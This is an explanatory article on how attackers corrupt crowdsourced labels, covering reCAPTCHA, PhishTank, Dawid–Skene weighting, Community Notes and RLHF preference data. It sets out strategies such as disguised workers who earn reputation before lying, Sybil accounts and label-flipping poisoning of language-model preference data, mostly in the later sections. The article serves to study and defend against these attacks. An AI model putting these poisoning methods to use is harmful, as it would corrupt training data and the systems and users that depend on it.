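The attackers could also get a false spelling accepted without being the first three people to see a word, as long as they reached three votes before the honest visitors reached 2.5. Allowing for this multiplies the estimates for 200,000 answers by four to ten, which raises the estimate for the burst to perhaps 20 words at most.

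Dilution protected the database, because honest votes far outnumbered malicious ones and random assignment stopped the attackers from concentrating their votes on the same words. If the group had been able to choose which words it was shown, 200,000 answers would have been enough to put three votes on each of about 66,000 words. *Method for labeling images through a computer game*, a patent, also uses random assignment, in a game where two players see the same image and try to type the same word. The players don't know who their partner is and can't communicate, so an attacker can't easily arrange to be paired with an accomplice.

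If the flood had worked, it would have damaged the digitised books but gained the attackers' programs very little. According to the 2008 paper, the system showed each different control word equally often, so "today" came up no more often than "abridged". If the same was true in 2009, thousands of images mislabelled with one obscene word would together have appeared about as often as a single ordinary word. A program that always typed the obscene word would have passed about one puzzle in 100,000, no better than a program that guessed at random.

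The developers estimated that typing the 200,000 puzzles took hundreds of hours, so typing 20 million by hand would have taken tens of thousands. Automated attacks have since made this kind of protection much weaker. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) describes several that worked against later versions of reCAPTCHA, one with 85% accuracy.

### What outsiders can verify

The claim that the flood failed comes from the people who ran reCAPTCHA. Ben Maurer, its chief engineer, wrote in the comments on Music Machinery that it had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. A reader objected that a flood of "cabbage" would work just as well. Maurer replied that they had other filters too, and that a false result was "essentially impossible" even without that one. He didn't describe the others, which is understandable for a security service, but it means outsiders can't judge them.

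Nobody outside the project appears to have published a count of corrupted words. The calculation above supports the developers, but it relies on their figure for the number of puzzles and their statement that the service assigned words at random. The figure is plausible, since the article quoted by Overland reports more than 10 million words a day, which at four people per word comes to 280 million answers a week, although these numbers may also have come from the project. Even if reCAPTCHA had served only 40 million puzzles a week, the same calculation would give about two mislabelled words. An undetected flaw in the random assignment would be more serious than an error in the volume, because it could give attackers the same words far more often.

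### The rigged poll

4chan's users rigged the poll, regardless of what happened to the labels. In *Quotes of the Day* (2009), Time announced that moot had won with 16,794,368 votes and said that its technical team had stopped "several attempts to hack the vote". The message spelled by the first letters was intact when the results appeared. Time later produced a video about the episode, listed in Music Machinery's *Posts Tagged time* as "When 4Chan gamed the TIME 100".

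The attackers cast most of the fraudulent votes before Time added reCAPTCHA. Replying to Scott C (2009) in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, reCAPTCHA's support team wrote that they had submitted tens of millions of votes before the change and about 200,000 after it. Some reports said that the group had hacked reCAPTCHA itself, and Music Machinery reworded its post after von Ahn asked it to make clear that they hadn't.

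A CAPTCHA can check that a person is voting, but it can't stop that person from voting thousands of times. An anonymous commenter on Hackaday's *Time's Poll Hacked* (2009), who claimed to have taken part, said that a couple of people had typed 40,000 puzzles between them. The group could give all of those poll votes to whichever candidates it wanted. Its plan for restoring the message assigned 109,174 votes to the basketball player Kobe Bryant alone. But reCAPTCHA decided which word each person saw, so the same people couldn't direct even three votes to a word of their choice in its label database.

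## PhishTank: volunteer votes on suspected phishing sites

reCAPTCHA decided which words each visitor saw, and the pranksters who attacked it had nothing to gain from any particular word. PhishTank, a public list of suspected phishing sites, has neither advantage. Its volunteers choose what to vote on, and a criminal with an account can vote on his own website.

Phishing sites imitate banks, shops and other organisations to trick people into entering passwords or card numbers. They make money only until someone takes them down or security software starts to block them, so their owners benefit from even a few extra hours off a public list. In 2007 attackers disrupted several anti-phishing websites with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic until it can't respond. Dishonest voting would be a less noticeable way to disrupt such websites.

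### From a report to a label

OpenDNS, an internet services company, launched PhishTank in October 2006. Users register with an email address, submit suspicious web addresses and vote on other people's submissions, choosing "is a phish", "is not a phish" or "I don't know". The site hides the running tally from users until they have voted, so that early votes don't influence later ones. When a submission has enough votes, PhishTank publishes the decision, and anyone can use the list in their own security software for free.

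PhishTank doesn't publish an exact acceptance threshold. The number of people needed to verify a phish depends on their voting history and is always more than one, according to PhishTank's *FAQ*. Seltzer (2006), in *Dive into the PhishTank*, reported at the launch that votes from users with a better reputation also count for more. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many accounts an attacker would need to win a vote.

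### Twenty-five moderators and everyone else

Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, analysed the web addresses that users submitted between February and September 2007. Voters reached a decision on 176,366 of them. In all, 3,798 users cast 881,511 votes, about five per decision.

That averages 232 votes per user, but hardly anyone was close to this number. PhishTank had 25 moderators, and it had invited many of its busiest voters to join them. The moderators cast 74% of all votes, or about 26,000 each, while everyone else averaged about 61.

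Moore and Clayton found that participation followed a power law, a pattern in which a few people do vastly more than the rest. Among users with more than 30 votes, the fraction who cast more than *x* votes was roughly

$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{30}\right)^{-0.646}$$

By this formula, about 23% of these users cast more than 300 votes, 5% more than 3,000 and 1.2% more than 30,000. A statistical test showed that the data were consistent with a power law, although other very lopsided distributions might fit as well.

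Engineers often design computer systems to keep working when up to a certain number of machines fail. Moore and Clayton point out that counting participants this way is misleading for a crowd in which one person may do as much work as thousands of others.

According to OpenDNS's *PhishTank Annual Report* (2007), the three busiest voters cast 43% of about 1.48 million votes in the year to September 2007. Users submitted 299,084 addresses that year, so each received about five votes on average, about two of them from those three people. If the busiest account had been used maliciously, the share of malicious votes would have risen from zero to 15%.

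The skew also gave some protection, because an attacker with a handful of votes would be voting against experienced moderators on almost every submission. Moore and Clayton thought criminals were probably too disorganised to bribe the moderators. A more ordinary risk is that the busiest volunteers lose interest. *How effective is the wisdom of crowds as a security mechanism?*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, warns that unverified sites might then pile up.

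### Sixteen hours behind

PhishTank took 46 hours on average to verify a submission, and a phishing site may have done most of its harm by then. The median was only 15 hours, because a few very slow decisions raised the average.

To see how much of this delay came from voting, Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with a company whose employees decided alone. For ordinary phishing sites that appeared on both lists during four weeks in July and August 2007, PhishTank received the report an average of 11 minutes before the company did. The company then took 8 seconds to verify each site, probably because the employee on duty often submitted and approved it in one step. PhishTank's decision came about 16 hours after the company's.

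The company's list was also slightly longer, with 8,730 ordinary sites to PhishTank's 8,296. The researchers couldn't compare accuracy, because the company's feed contained no record of the reports it had rejected. We therefore know how much time the extra votes added, but not how many mistakes they prevented.

Delay also leaves items unlabelled. Of the 200,908 addresses submitted, 12% went offline before voters reached a decision. These no longer need blocking, but their owners may have robbed people while the sites were online, and anyone collecting training data has lost those examples.

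Much of the voting was unnecessary. A criminal group known as the rock-phish gang put a different web address in each email, although the addresses led to the same few sites. PhishTank treated each address as a new item, so 3,260 of the gang's domains accounted for 60% of submissions and attracted 550,851 votes, or about 169 per domain. Five votes per domain would have totalled about 16,000.

PhishTank's verification times later varied widely. The median was 4 hours 8 minutes in PhishTank's *Stats › April 2013* (2013) and almost 35 days in PhishTank's *Stats › January 2017* (2017). It fell to 13 hours 28 minutes in PhishTank's *Stats › May 2017* (2017), but this overstates the recovery because the median covers only submissions that received a decision. The number of decisions was 55% of the number of submissions in April 2013 and 11% in May 2017. Many sites were already offline when users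 reported them, and PhishTank doesn't allow votes on those.

### When every voter is wrong

Voters rejected only 3% of submissions in the 2007 data. Most of these were honest mistakes, such as ordinary spam or other kinds of scam. Errors in the published decisions were harder to find because PhishTank overwrote any decision it reversed and kept no public record of the change. Moore and Clayton rechecked the records periodically and caught 42 reversals. In 39 of them, voters had wrongly labelled a site as phishing, and in the other three they had cleared a phishing site. Of the 39 wrongly labelled sites, 30 were legitimate, mostly banks, and nine were scams that weren't phishing. The legitimate sites included the main addresses of eBay and Fifth Third Bank.

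Forty-two errors in about 176,000 decisions is roughly one in 4,200. The true rate must be at least this high, since a mistake counted only if someone disputed it and PhishTank reversed it. Owners of legitimate websites have good reason to dispute a false accusation, but a criminal whose site was wrongly judged legitimate won't report the mistake.

Twelve of the 42 wrong decisions were unanimous. Moore and Clayton report that about 97% of all decisions were unanimous, so voters can't have disagreed often. If five people voted on each submission and made mistakes independently, an error rate of about 0.6% per person would produce that much agreement. All five would then be wrong about once in 120 billion decisions. Even with three voters per submission, the whole dataset should contain less than one unanimous error. Chance could explain the twelve unanimous errors if only two people voted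 on each submission, but the paper doesn't give the number of voters.

Shared confusion is a more likely explanation. The most common mistake was to condemn the site of a small bank or credit union that used a different domain name for its online banking. Such a site looks suspicious to almost everyone, so requiring unanimity doesn't help.

Moore and Clayton also looked for signs that bad voters acted together. They could see who had voted on each submission and how the votes split, but not how each user had voted, so they counted how often each user took part in a disputed decision. Users with fewer than 100 votes did so 14% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the most active. The 161 users who cast most of their votes on disputed submissions had voted on the same items nearly ninety times as often as chance would predict. *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (Moore, 2008)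 gives a ratio of about a thousand for a slightly different group of users.

Some of the overlap that makes either ratio look like collusion comes from how the researchers selected the group. Only about 3% of submissions were disputed, so people who voted mainly on disputed submissions were bound to often vote on the same ones. Moore and Clayton considered honest mistakes more likely than collusion, though they couldn't rule out that some of the accounts belonged to the same person.

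### A selfish attacker and an undermining one

Moore and Clayton describe two kinds of attacker. The selfish attacker wants to protect her own phishing sites, so she votes "not a phish" when someone reports them. She doesn't care what happens to other criminals and is willing to vote against their sites. She needs to win only a few votes, and a long delay may help her almost as much as a win.

The undermining attacker wants people to stop trusting PhishTank. He submits legitimate websites and quickly votes to label them as phishing, and he may also vote to clear real phishing sites. A few well-chosen targets could be enough, because users will soon abandon a list that blocks eBay.

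The paper shows that PhishTank was vulnerable to vote rigging but reports no case of it. The researchers did not know how individuals voted, so they would have struggled to recognise a successful attack.

### Why a good record costs so little

PhishTank could limit the number of votes per user, but this would hurt its best volunteers most. A cap of 1,000 votes over the eight months would have discarded at least 71% of all votes, since the 25 moderators alone cast 652,625. An attacker could avoid the cap with Sybil accounts. Many phishers also control botnets, networks of other people's infected computers, so Moore and Clayton doubt that even a strict rule of one person, one vote would stop them.

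Another option is to ignore new users until they have voted correctly enough times. PhishTank's developers told the researchers that they already did this and also weighted votes by each user's accuracy over time. But 97% of decided submissions were phishing sites, so a user who always votes "phish" will be right 97% of the time. If passing required 90 correct votes out of the first 100, such a user would pass more than 99.9% of the time. If half the submissions were legitimate, the same user would get about 50 right and have almost no chance of passing.

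The selfish attacker would have to help expose other criminals to build a reputation, but she could keep this help to a minimum by voting on the rock-phish gang's addresses. Their format was so recognisable that a program could pick them out and vote correctly on thousands of them. Most were duplicates, so her votes would add almost nothing to the list. She could then use her reputation to protect her own sites.

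Banning users after a fixed number of errors fails because people who do a lot of work also make a lot of mistakes. The account "antiphishing" made the most invalid submissions, 578, but was also among the largest contributors of valid ones.

An error rate adjusts for how much work a user does, but it is still a poor test. Ignoring everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would have excluded 44% of submitters and lost 5% of the phishing addresses. The same limit on votes would let an attacker lie once for every 19 easy votes she got right. She might be able to lie more often, because if PhishTank judges votes by the final decision, a lie that wins counts as a correct vote.

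Moore and Clayton's best suggestion was to let only trusted moderators vote when PhishTank suspects an attack. Moderators were already casting 3.7 votes per decision, so they might have managed without other voters. However, about 1% of their submissions were wrong, and relying on moderators alone would mean giving up open voting during an attack. The restriction would also come too late if a patient attacker had already earned an invitation to become a moderator.

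A good voting record would be harder to fake if it depended on difficult decisions. Light Blue Touchpaper suggests automating the obvious cases and leaving the hard ones to people, which would remove most of the easy votes. PhishTank could also score users separately on legitimate websites, where someone who always votes "phish" gets every vote wrong.

### PhishTank today

Cisco's security research group, Talos, now runs PhishTank. Its FAQ mentions plans to rewrite the whole system but gives no date. The labels are still in use. CircleID's *Phishers Exploit Cybercrime Supply Chain Despite Availability of Effective Countermeasures* (2024) describes a study that collected nearly four million phishing reports from four sources, including PhishTank. Nobody seems to have repeated Moore and Clayton's audit of the labels. Talos weighs PhishTank's decisions alongside hundreds of other sources when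 choosing which sites to block, so a rigged vote alone would not decide what Cisco's customers can visit.

PhishTank's home page, *Join the fight against phishing*, still invites people to register. But a website owner complained on Cisco Community that registration was closed to newcomers, so he couldn't dispute a false accusation. The site's own counters support his claim. PhishTank had 184,652 users when it had received about 8.3 million submissions, and only 16 more when the total reached 9.1 million. Closing registration keeps out new Sybil accounts but doesn't affect any that attackers already have.

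Voting has also become far more concentrated than it was in 2007. Four accounts cast 95% of the roughly 2.05 million votes added between those two sets of counters. Each added about 488,500 votes, and their totals differed by fewer than 200. The three accounts with the most votes overall added 39 between them. Over the same period, PhishTank verified about 471,000 submissions as phishing, so the four accounts may have voted on nearly all of them.

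PhishTank's counters don't show who runs these accounts. They could belong to Cisco, to a group of dedicated volunteers or to one person with a program, and nothing suggests that their votes are dishonest. But their similar totals suggest that the accounts vote together. If one person or program controls all four, the rule that verification always takes more than one person offers very little protection.

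## Attackers who earn trust under weighted voting

PhishTank gives more influence to users with a good voting record, and many other requesters do something similar. A plain majority vote counts careful and bored workers equally, so a requester who can tell them apart gets better labels from the same number of votes by giving the careful workers more weight.

In a typical case, described in *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts by their attitude to Brexit, with eight workers on each post. Agreement in the first two batches was lower than expected, and a manual check found several prolific workers who hadn't read the text. These workers had met the platform's usual entry requirements. Many requesters fear bad reviews and don't reject poor work, so careless workers keep high approval ratings. The researchers removed anyone who matched the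 majority of the other seven workers less than 25% of the time. Later they admitted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time.

Weighted voting gives more weight to workers who agree with the crowd more often. Attackers can therefore earn trust by agreeing with the crowd when it helps them.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the best-known method for weighting votes in 1979. Requesters have widely adopted it, according to *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018). It needs no control questions because it estimates the true labels and the workers' reliability together from the votes alone.

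The model represents each worker by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each label to items of each true class. With only cars and trucks, two numbers determine the table: α, the probability that the worker says "truck" when the photograph shows a truck, and β, the probability that they say "car" when it shows a car. Keeping α and β separate makes it possible to detect workers who always give the same label.

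The requester needs the true labels to measure the workers, and needs to know the workers to infer the true labels. Dawid and Skene's method gets round this by starting with a rough guess and alternating between two steps. In the first, it holds each worker's α and β fixed and calculates ω, the probability that a photograph shows a truck:

$$\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\prod_{\text{``truck'' votes}}\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\beta_i}\;\prod_{\text{``car'' votes}}\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\beta_i}$$

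Here π is the estimated share of trucks in the whole collection, and *i* stands for the worker who cast the vote. In the second step, the method holds these probabilities fixed and recalculates π as their average, along with each worker's reliability:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_{i\text{ said ``truck''}}\omega_j}{\sum_{j}\omega_j},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\sum_{i\text{ said ``car''}}(1-\omega_j)}{\sum_{j}(1-\omega_j)}$$

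The sums run over the photographs *j* that worker *i* labelled. The two steps repeat until the values converge, and the requester accepts "truck" wherever ω is above one half.

### A saboteur and six photographs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Sam label the same six photographs. Ana gets all six right, Ben gets one wrong, and Sam gets all six wrong.

| Photograph | True label | Ana | Ben | Sam | Majority |
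|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | truck | truck | truck | car | truck |
| 3 | truck | truck | car | car | **car** |
| 4, 5 and 6 | car | car | car | truck | car |

The majority vote gets photograph 3 wrong because Sam's lie matches Ben's mistake. The Dawid–Skene model can use each photograph's share of "truck" votes as the first guess of the probability that it shows a truck. This probability is ⅔ for photographs 1 and 2 and ⅓ for the other four, and the six values add up to 8/3. Sam said "truck" only on the last three photographs, whose probabilities add up to 1, so his α is 1 divided by 8/3, or 0.375. Similar calculations give his β as 0.4, Ana's α and β as 0.625 and 0.6, and Ben's as 0.5 and 0.8. The estimated share of trucks is 4/9.

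For photograph 3, the odds of a truck start at 0.8. Ana's "truck" multiplies them by 0.625/0.4, or 1.56. Ben's "car" multiplies them by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Sam also said "car", but his vote raises the odds, multiplying them by 0.625/0.4. The result is 1.22, or a 55% probability of a truck, so the label has already changed from "car", which was wrong, to "truck". A second round raises the probability to 80% and a third to 98%. By then, Sam's estimated accuracy is 2% on trucks and 7% on cars.

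Sam's vote for "car" now counts as evidence for "truck", so a saboteur who always lies ends up helping the requester. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses the same principle to train AI systems on feedback from several experts, giving each a trust score that can be positive, zero or negative. But the correction depends on a mostly correct first guess. If Ben were a second saboteur, the same arithmetic would give the two liars positive weights and reverse Ana's votes.

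*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which two of twelve annotators were adversaries and each item received five votes. Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4% of the labels, compared with 88.1% for a simpler reliability-weighted vote and 87.3% for majority voting. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversaries, Dawid–Skene's lead over the other two methods shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

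### Agreeing where the attacker can't win

Sam is easy to correct because he disagrees with everyone on everything. Miao and colleagues introduced the idea that cleverer attackers would disguise themselves by voting with the crowd on items where they have little chance of changing the result. This raises their estimated reliability, which gives their votes more weight on items where they do have a chance.

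Miao and colleagues write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\text{malicious votes}}\;\; F+\lambda\sum_{\text{malicious workers}}(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$$

*F* is the number of accepted labels that flip, and λ sets how much the attacker values a good reputation compared with flipped labels. The outer level chooses the malicious votes. The inner level runs the requester's Dawid–Skene calculation on all the votes, honest and malicious, because both *F* and the reliability scores depend on its output. The method alternates between the levels, recalculating what the requester would conclude and then adjusting the malicious votes.

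To measure the worst case, Miao and colleagues assume the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every honest vote, perhaps from eavesdropping on traffic between workers and the platform. But the attacker can't choose which items to label. Each malicious worker receives a random selection of items, as many as the average honest worker labels, so the share of malicious workers is close to the share of malicious votes. The experiments varied this share from 3% to 27% on three real datasets.

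| Task | Items | Honest workers | Honest votes per item | Most labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this smile genuine? | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 | nearly 50% |
| Do two listings describe the same product? | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | at most about 30% |
| Is this tweet about a company positive? | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | at most about 2% |

For comparison, the researchers also tested malicious workers who voted at random and others who always voted against the expected label. On the smiles, with 27% of workers malicious, neither group had more than a marginal effect. With 5% malicious, the disguised workers scored well on both α and β compared with the honest ones. The random voters scored around 0.5, and those who always voted against the expected label scored far lower.

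In one test, two disguised workers changed more than 10% of the smile labels (over 213). They cast 250 votes each, which together made up less than 3% of all votes.

The attack affected the tweets much less, probably because each had 20 honest votes. It affected the smiles more than the products, even though the smiles had more votes per item, perhaps because people disagree more about whether a smile is genuine. Some of the changes may also have been corrections, since the study compared the labels with those accepted before the attack, not with the truth.

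The attack weakened when the attacker could see the honest votes on only some items. With 3% of workers malicious and the honest votes visible on 30% of items, it still did more damage than either crude strategy.

### An unknown rule and a free choice of items

A real attacker may not know how the requester combines votes, but can often choose which items to label. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack for these conditions. The attacker plans against a substitute voting rule, hoping the plan will also work against the real one, and favours items on which honest workers already disagree.

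They tested it on eight rules: majority voting; weighted majority voting; Dawid–Skene; ZenCrowd, a simpler relative of Dawid–Skene that gives each worker a single accuracy score; GLAD, which also estimates each item's difficulty; and KOS, VI-BP and CATD, which also allow for differences in reliability. Attacks planned against Dawid–Skene or ZenCrowd carried over best to the other rules, so keeping the rule secret offers limited protection.

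The next table shows the average share of correct labels that these plans turned into wrong ones, with five malicious workers in each dataset. The paper reports the malicious share of workers. Their share of votes is calculated here, assuming each labelled half the items, as the experiment's settings imply.

| Task | Honest votes per item | Malicious share of workers | Malicious share of votes | Correct labels made wrong |
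|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Tweets | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Products | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

In the product task, the attackers were fewer than 3% of the workers but cast nearly half the votes. Five of them voting together on half the items would outnumber the three honest voters on each one, so they could spoil half the dataset under a plain majority vote without disguising themselves. A limit on how many items one account may label would have prevented most of this damage. The sentence task is better evidence of the attack's strength, because five attackers can't outvote ten honest workers who agree.

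Chen and colleagues also compared their attack with the 2018 attack when the attackers could see honest votes on only 30% of the items. The attackers planned against Dawid–Skene, but the requester used weighted majority voting. The new attack succeeded 5.7 times as often on average, with five malicious workers in three of the datasets and one in the fourth.

To pass as honest, malicious workers also have to do well on control questions. In a test with ten randomly chosen control questions, their average accuracy on the four datasets, in the table's order, was 75%, 74%, 87% and 91%, against 84%, 84%, 80% and 79% for honest workers. The paper concludes that its malicious workers look more able than normal ones, but these figures show that only for the last two datasets. Even on the first two, ten questions are too few to catch them reliably. A worker who is right 75% of the time will get at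 least eight out of ten right about 54% of the time, compared with 79% for one who is right 84% of the time.

### What a good record is worth

The weights themselves show why patience pays. In ZenCrowd, a worker with estimated accuracy *r* has a vote with weight

$$w=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

| Estimated accuracy | Weight | Equivalent number of 70% workers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 |
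| 90% | 2.20 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.4 |

On a difficult task where honest workers are right 70% of the time, an attacker who matches the accepted label on 95 of 100 items can outvote three honest workers on any of the other five. On an easier task where honest workers are right 90% of the time, the same attacker can outvote one of them but not two. A good record therefore gives an attacker the most influence on difficult tasks, which are also where weighting seems most attractive to the requester.

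Equal voting limits the damage from a patient attacker, because each account has one vote per item even after 95 honest answers. But it can't suppress a crude attacker like Sam, who keeps a full vote however often he lies. Neither equal nor weighted voting limits how many accounts an attacker can open.

The patient attacker must supply many correct labels for each false one, but these can be as easy to produce, and of as little use to the requester, as votes on the rock-phish gang's addresses. Benchmarks can miss patient attackers altogether. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), for example, creates its adversaries by flipping or randomising all of some annotators' labels, so it tests resistance to people like Sam.

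A compromise is to learn weights but limit their influence. The requester could treat every worker as at most 90% accurate, which would cap each weight at 2.2. For numerical answers, *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* proposes dividing workers into groups and taking the median of the groups' weighted averages. A single trusted attacker can then distort only one group's average. The defence substantially reduced errors in the paper's experiments, but attackers with accounts in most groups could still move the median.

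### Community Notes

The largest recent tests of this trade-off use data from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Contributors write short notes about misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. X's algorithm scores notes higher when they win support from people who usually disagree. After adjusting for raters' differences of opinion, it gives every rater equal influence on a note's score.

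*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) replaced equal influence with a learned weight for each rater, using 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The weights stayed close to one, and 98% of raters had between 0.48 and 1.45 times normal influence. Even so, the new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the old one's accuracy. Nobody knows the true quality of a note, so the researchers judged each method against its own later estimates.

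The learned weights also separated crude attackers from honest raters. When the researchers made some raters vote at random, vote along ideological lines or always vote "helpful", those raters' average weight fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters stayed at one or slightly above.

Coordinated raters with an established record were harder to stop. Goyal and colleagues simulated groups of raters, each with at least 50 past ratings, who gave the lowest score to selected high-quality notes. Compared with giving every rater equal influence, using the learned weights reduced the resulting shift in the notes' scores by 8% when groups of ten attacked ten notes each, and by 39% when groups of forty attacked forty. The smaller attack was probably harder to suppress because ten false ratings damage a long record less than forty do. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a reputation score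 gives people a reason to manipulate it.

Giving raters equal influence is not safe either. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which coordinated raters could completely suppress targeted helpful notes while leaving others largely unaffected.

On Community Notes, an attacker can also make accounts look independent of one another. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated accounts that first built rating histories like those of people with different views and then supported the same note. With fewer than ten extra ratings, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could pass the threshold for public display, but no note already rated unhelpful could.

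The researchers estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, almost all of it for maintaining ten accounts for a month. This appears to exclude the cost of building the accounts' rating histories. Each account in the simulation had cast 100 earlier ratings, which would add $50 in total at the paper's price of five cents per rating. The simulation also leaves out X's other safeguards, such as detecting accounts that repeatedly rate together. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, which gave them the means to fix the problem and an interest in how serious it appears.

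X's new defence recalculates a note's score from ratings that the platform requested, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the original. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts if the platform requested ratings from a random 1% of raters. As with reCAPTCHA's random assignment, attackers can't count on using a trusted account on the item they want to target.

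Similar attacks have appeared in other systems that keep reputation scores. *MiniRep* (2026) considers groups of AI agents that vote on an answer. A malicious agent can answer honestly until it has a high reputation, then submit a wrong answer. *MiniRep*'s defence limits the combined influence of agents that look like clones. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) try to stop attackers from gradually gaining trust when many participants train a shared model.

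### Preference labels for language models

Developers of language models collect preference labels by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attack is label flipping by a malicious annotator. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), such an attack is harder to plan because its effect on the trained model is indirect.

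*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that developers have usually given every annotator equal weight, and proposes adjusting the weights to reflect each annotator's past accuracy. This would reduce the influence of annotators who often give bad labels, but a patient attacker could gain influence by labelling accurately at first. Accuracy is also harder to define for preferences than for labels of objects such as trucks. Two honest people may prefer different answers, so a system that rewards agreement can penalise someone for having unusual taste.

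Some annotators may mislead the developer without wanting to damage the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers people who misreport their preferences to pull the model towards their own views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that annotators will behave strategically once they understand the aggregation rule, and suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than simple averaging.

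*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a weight to each comparison instead of each annotator. A weight of one means the label matches the true preference, and a weight of zero means it is the reverse. Training lowers the weights of labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. An annotator can't earn trust with honest labels and use it later to get false ones accepted, because weights don't carry over from one comparison to the next. But the method relies on most comparisons being reliable. If attackers supply most of the labels on a narrow subject, training may lower the weights of the honest labels instead.

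## Voting rules compared under simulated attack

Weighted rules such as Dawid–Skene can turn a crude liar's votes into useful evidence, but they also benefit attackers who lie selectively. Whether a requester should use one depends on the attack, and sometimes it can't improve on a plain majority vote. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) shows when a majority vote already gives the best possible label for every item.

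### When a plain majority is the best rule

Their main result covers two classes and an odd number of votes from independent workers who are equally reliable and better than random. They compare majority voting with an ideal rule that knows how accurate the workers are and how common each class is. If workers are right with probability *p* on both classes, and a share π of the photographs shows trucks, the two rules always choose the same label exactly when

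$$1-p<\pi<p$$

In words, the workers' accuracy must exceed the share of the more common class. This is because the narrowest majority leads by one vote and the other votes cancel out, so it gives only as much evidence as a single vote. At *p* = 0.9, one vote multiplies the odds by nine. If only 5% of the photographs show trucks, the odds against a truck are 19 to one before anyone votes, so a photograph with two votes for "truck" and one for "car" is still more likely to show a car.

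Purificato and colleagues simulated a dataset with 80% of its items in one class and three votes per item from workers who were right 70% of the time. Majority voting got 78.6% of the labels right and the ideal rule 84.1%. Assigning every item to the larger class, without using any votes, would have got about 80% right.

Attackers are less reliable than honest workers, no better than random, and not independent if they collude. Purificato and colleagues leave adversarial workers to future work. But under random assignment, if the requester ignores who cast each vote, the formula still works with the crowd's average accuracy, which was 72% in the worked example. In that example, a majority vote is the best rule of this kind only if neither class makes up more than 72% of the photographs.

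However, ignoring who cast each vote wastes a lot of information. With three votes per photograph, the majority in that example was right 80.9% of the time. If there were equal numbers of cars and trucks, a rule that reversed the votes of accounts known to always lie could be right 98.6% of the time.

A targeted attack causes a different problem. Suppose the attackers call every truck a car but label cars as well as anyone else. This lowers the crowd's average accuracy on trucks, α, and leaves its accuracy on cars, β, unchanged. For unequal α and β, the condition becomes

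$$\frac{R^{k/2}}{\sqrt{\rho}}<\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}<R^{k/2}\sqrt{\rho},\qquad R=\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\beta(1-\beta)},\quad \rho=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}$$

The vote count *k* now matters. With α = 0.72, β = 0.9 and equal numbers of cars and trucks, majority voting is still the best rule for three votes but not for nine. A photograph with five votes for "car" and four for "truck" is almost eight times as likely to show a truck as a car, because people rarely call a car a truck by mistake. Accepting "truck" on four votes out of nine would cut the share of mislabelled trucks from 7.6% to 1.8% and raise the share of mislabelled cars from 0.1% to 0.8%. The requester would have to know whether the attackers were mislabelling trucks or cars, since the same threshold would help attackers who wanted cars labelled as trucks.

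Requesters don't normally know α, β or π, so Purificato and colleagues also show how to check the condition with estimates. They suggest estimation methods that use agreement between workers and assume that workers are better than random, individually or on average. Attackers can distort this check as well as the labels.

### Allowing for difficult items

A worker who mislabels a blurred photograph may be just as able as one who labels a clear one correctly. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, takes this into account. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* applies it to crowdsourced labels, with workers as the candidates and items as the questions. In the simplest model, a worker with ability θ labels an item of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

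$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

Like Dawid–Skene, the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating each worker's reliability, but it also estimates the difficulty of each item. More elaborate versions account for lucky guesses, how sharply each item separates good workers from bad ones, and which classes each worker confuses.

The next table gives F1 scores without attackers, in per cent, for majority voting, Dawid–Skene and one of the six new models. F1 combines precision and recall. The new model is a simple one that includes each worker's typical confusions.

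| Task | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Item-response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
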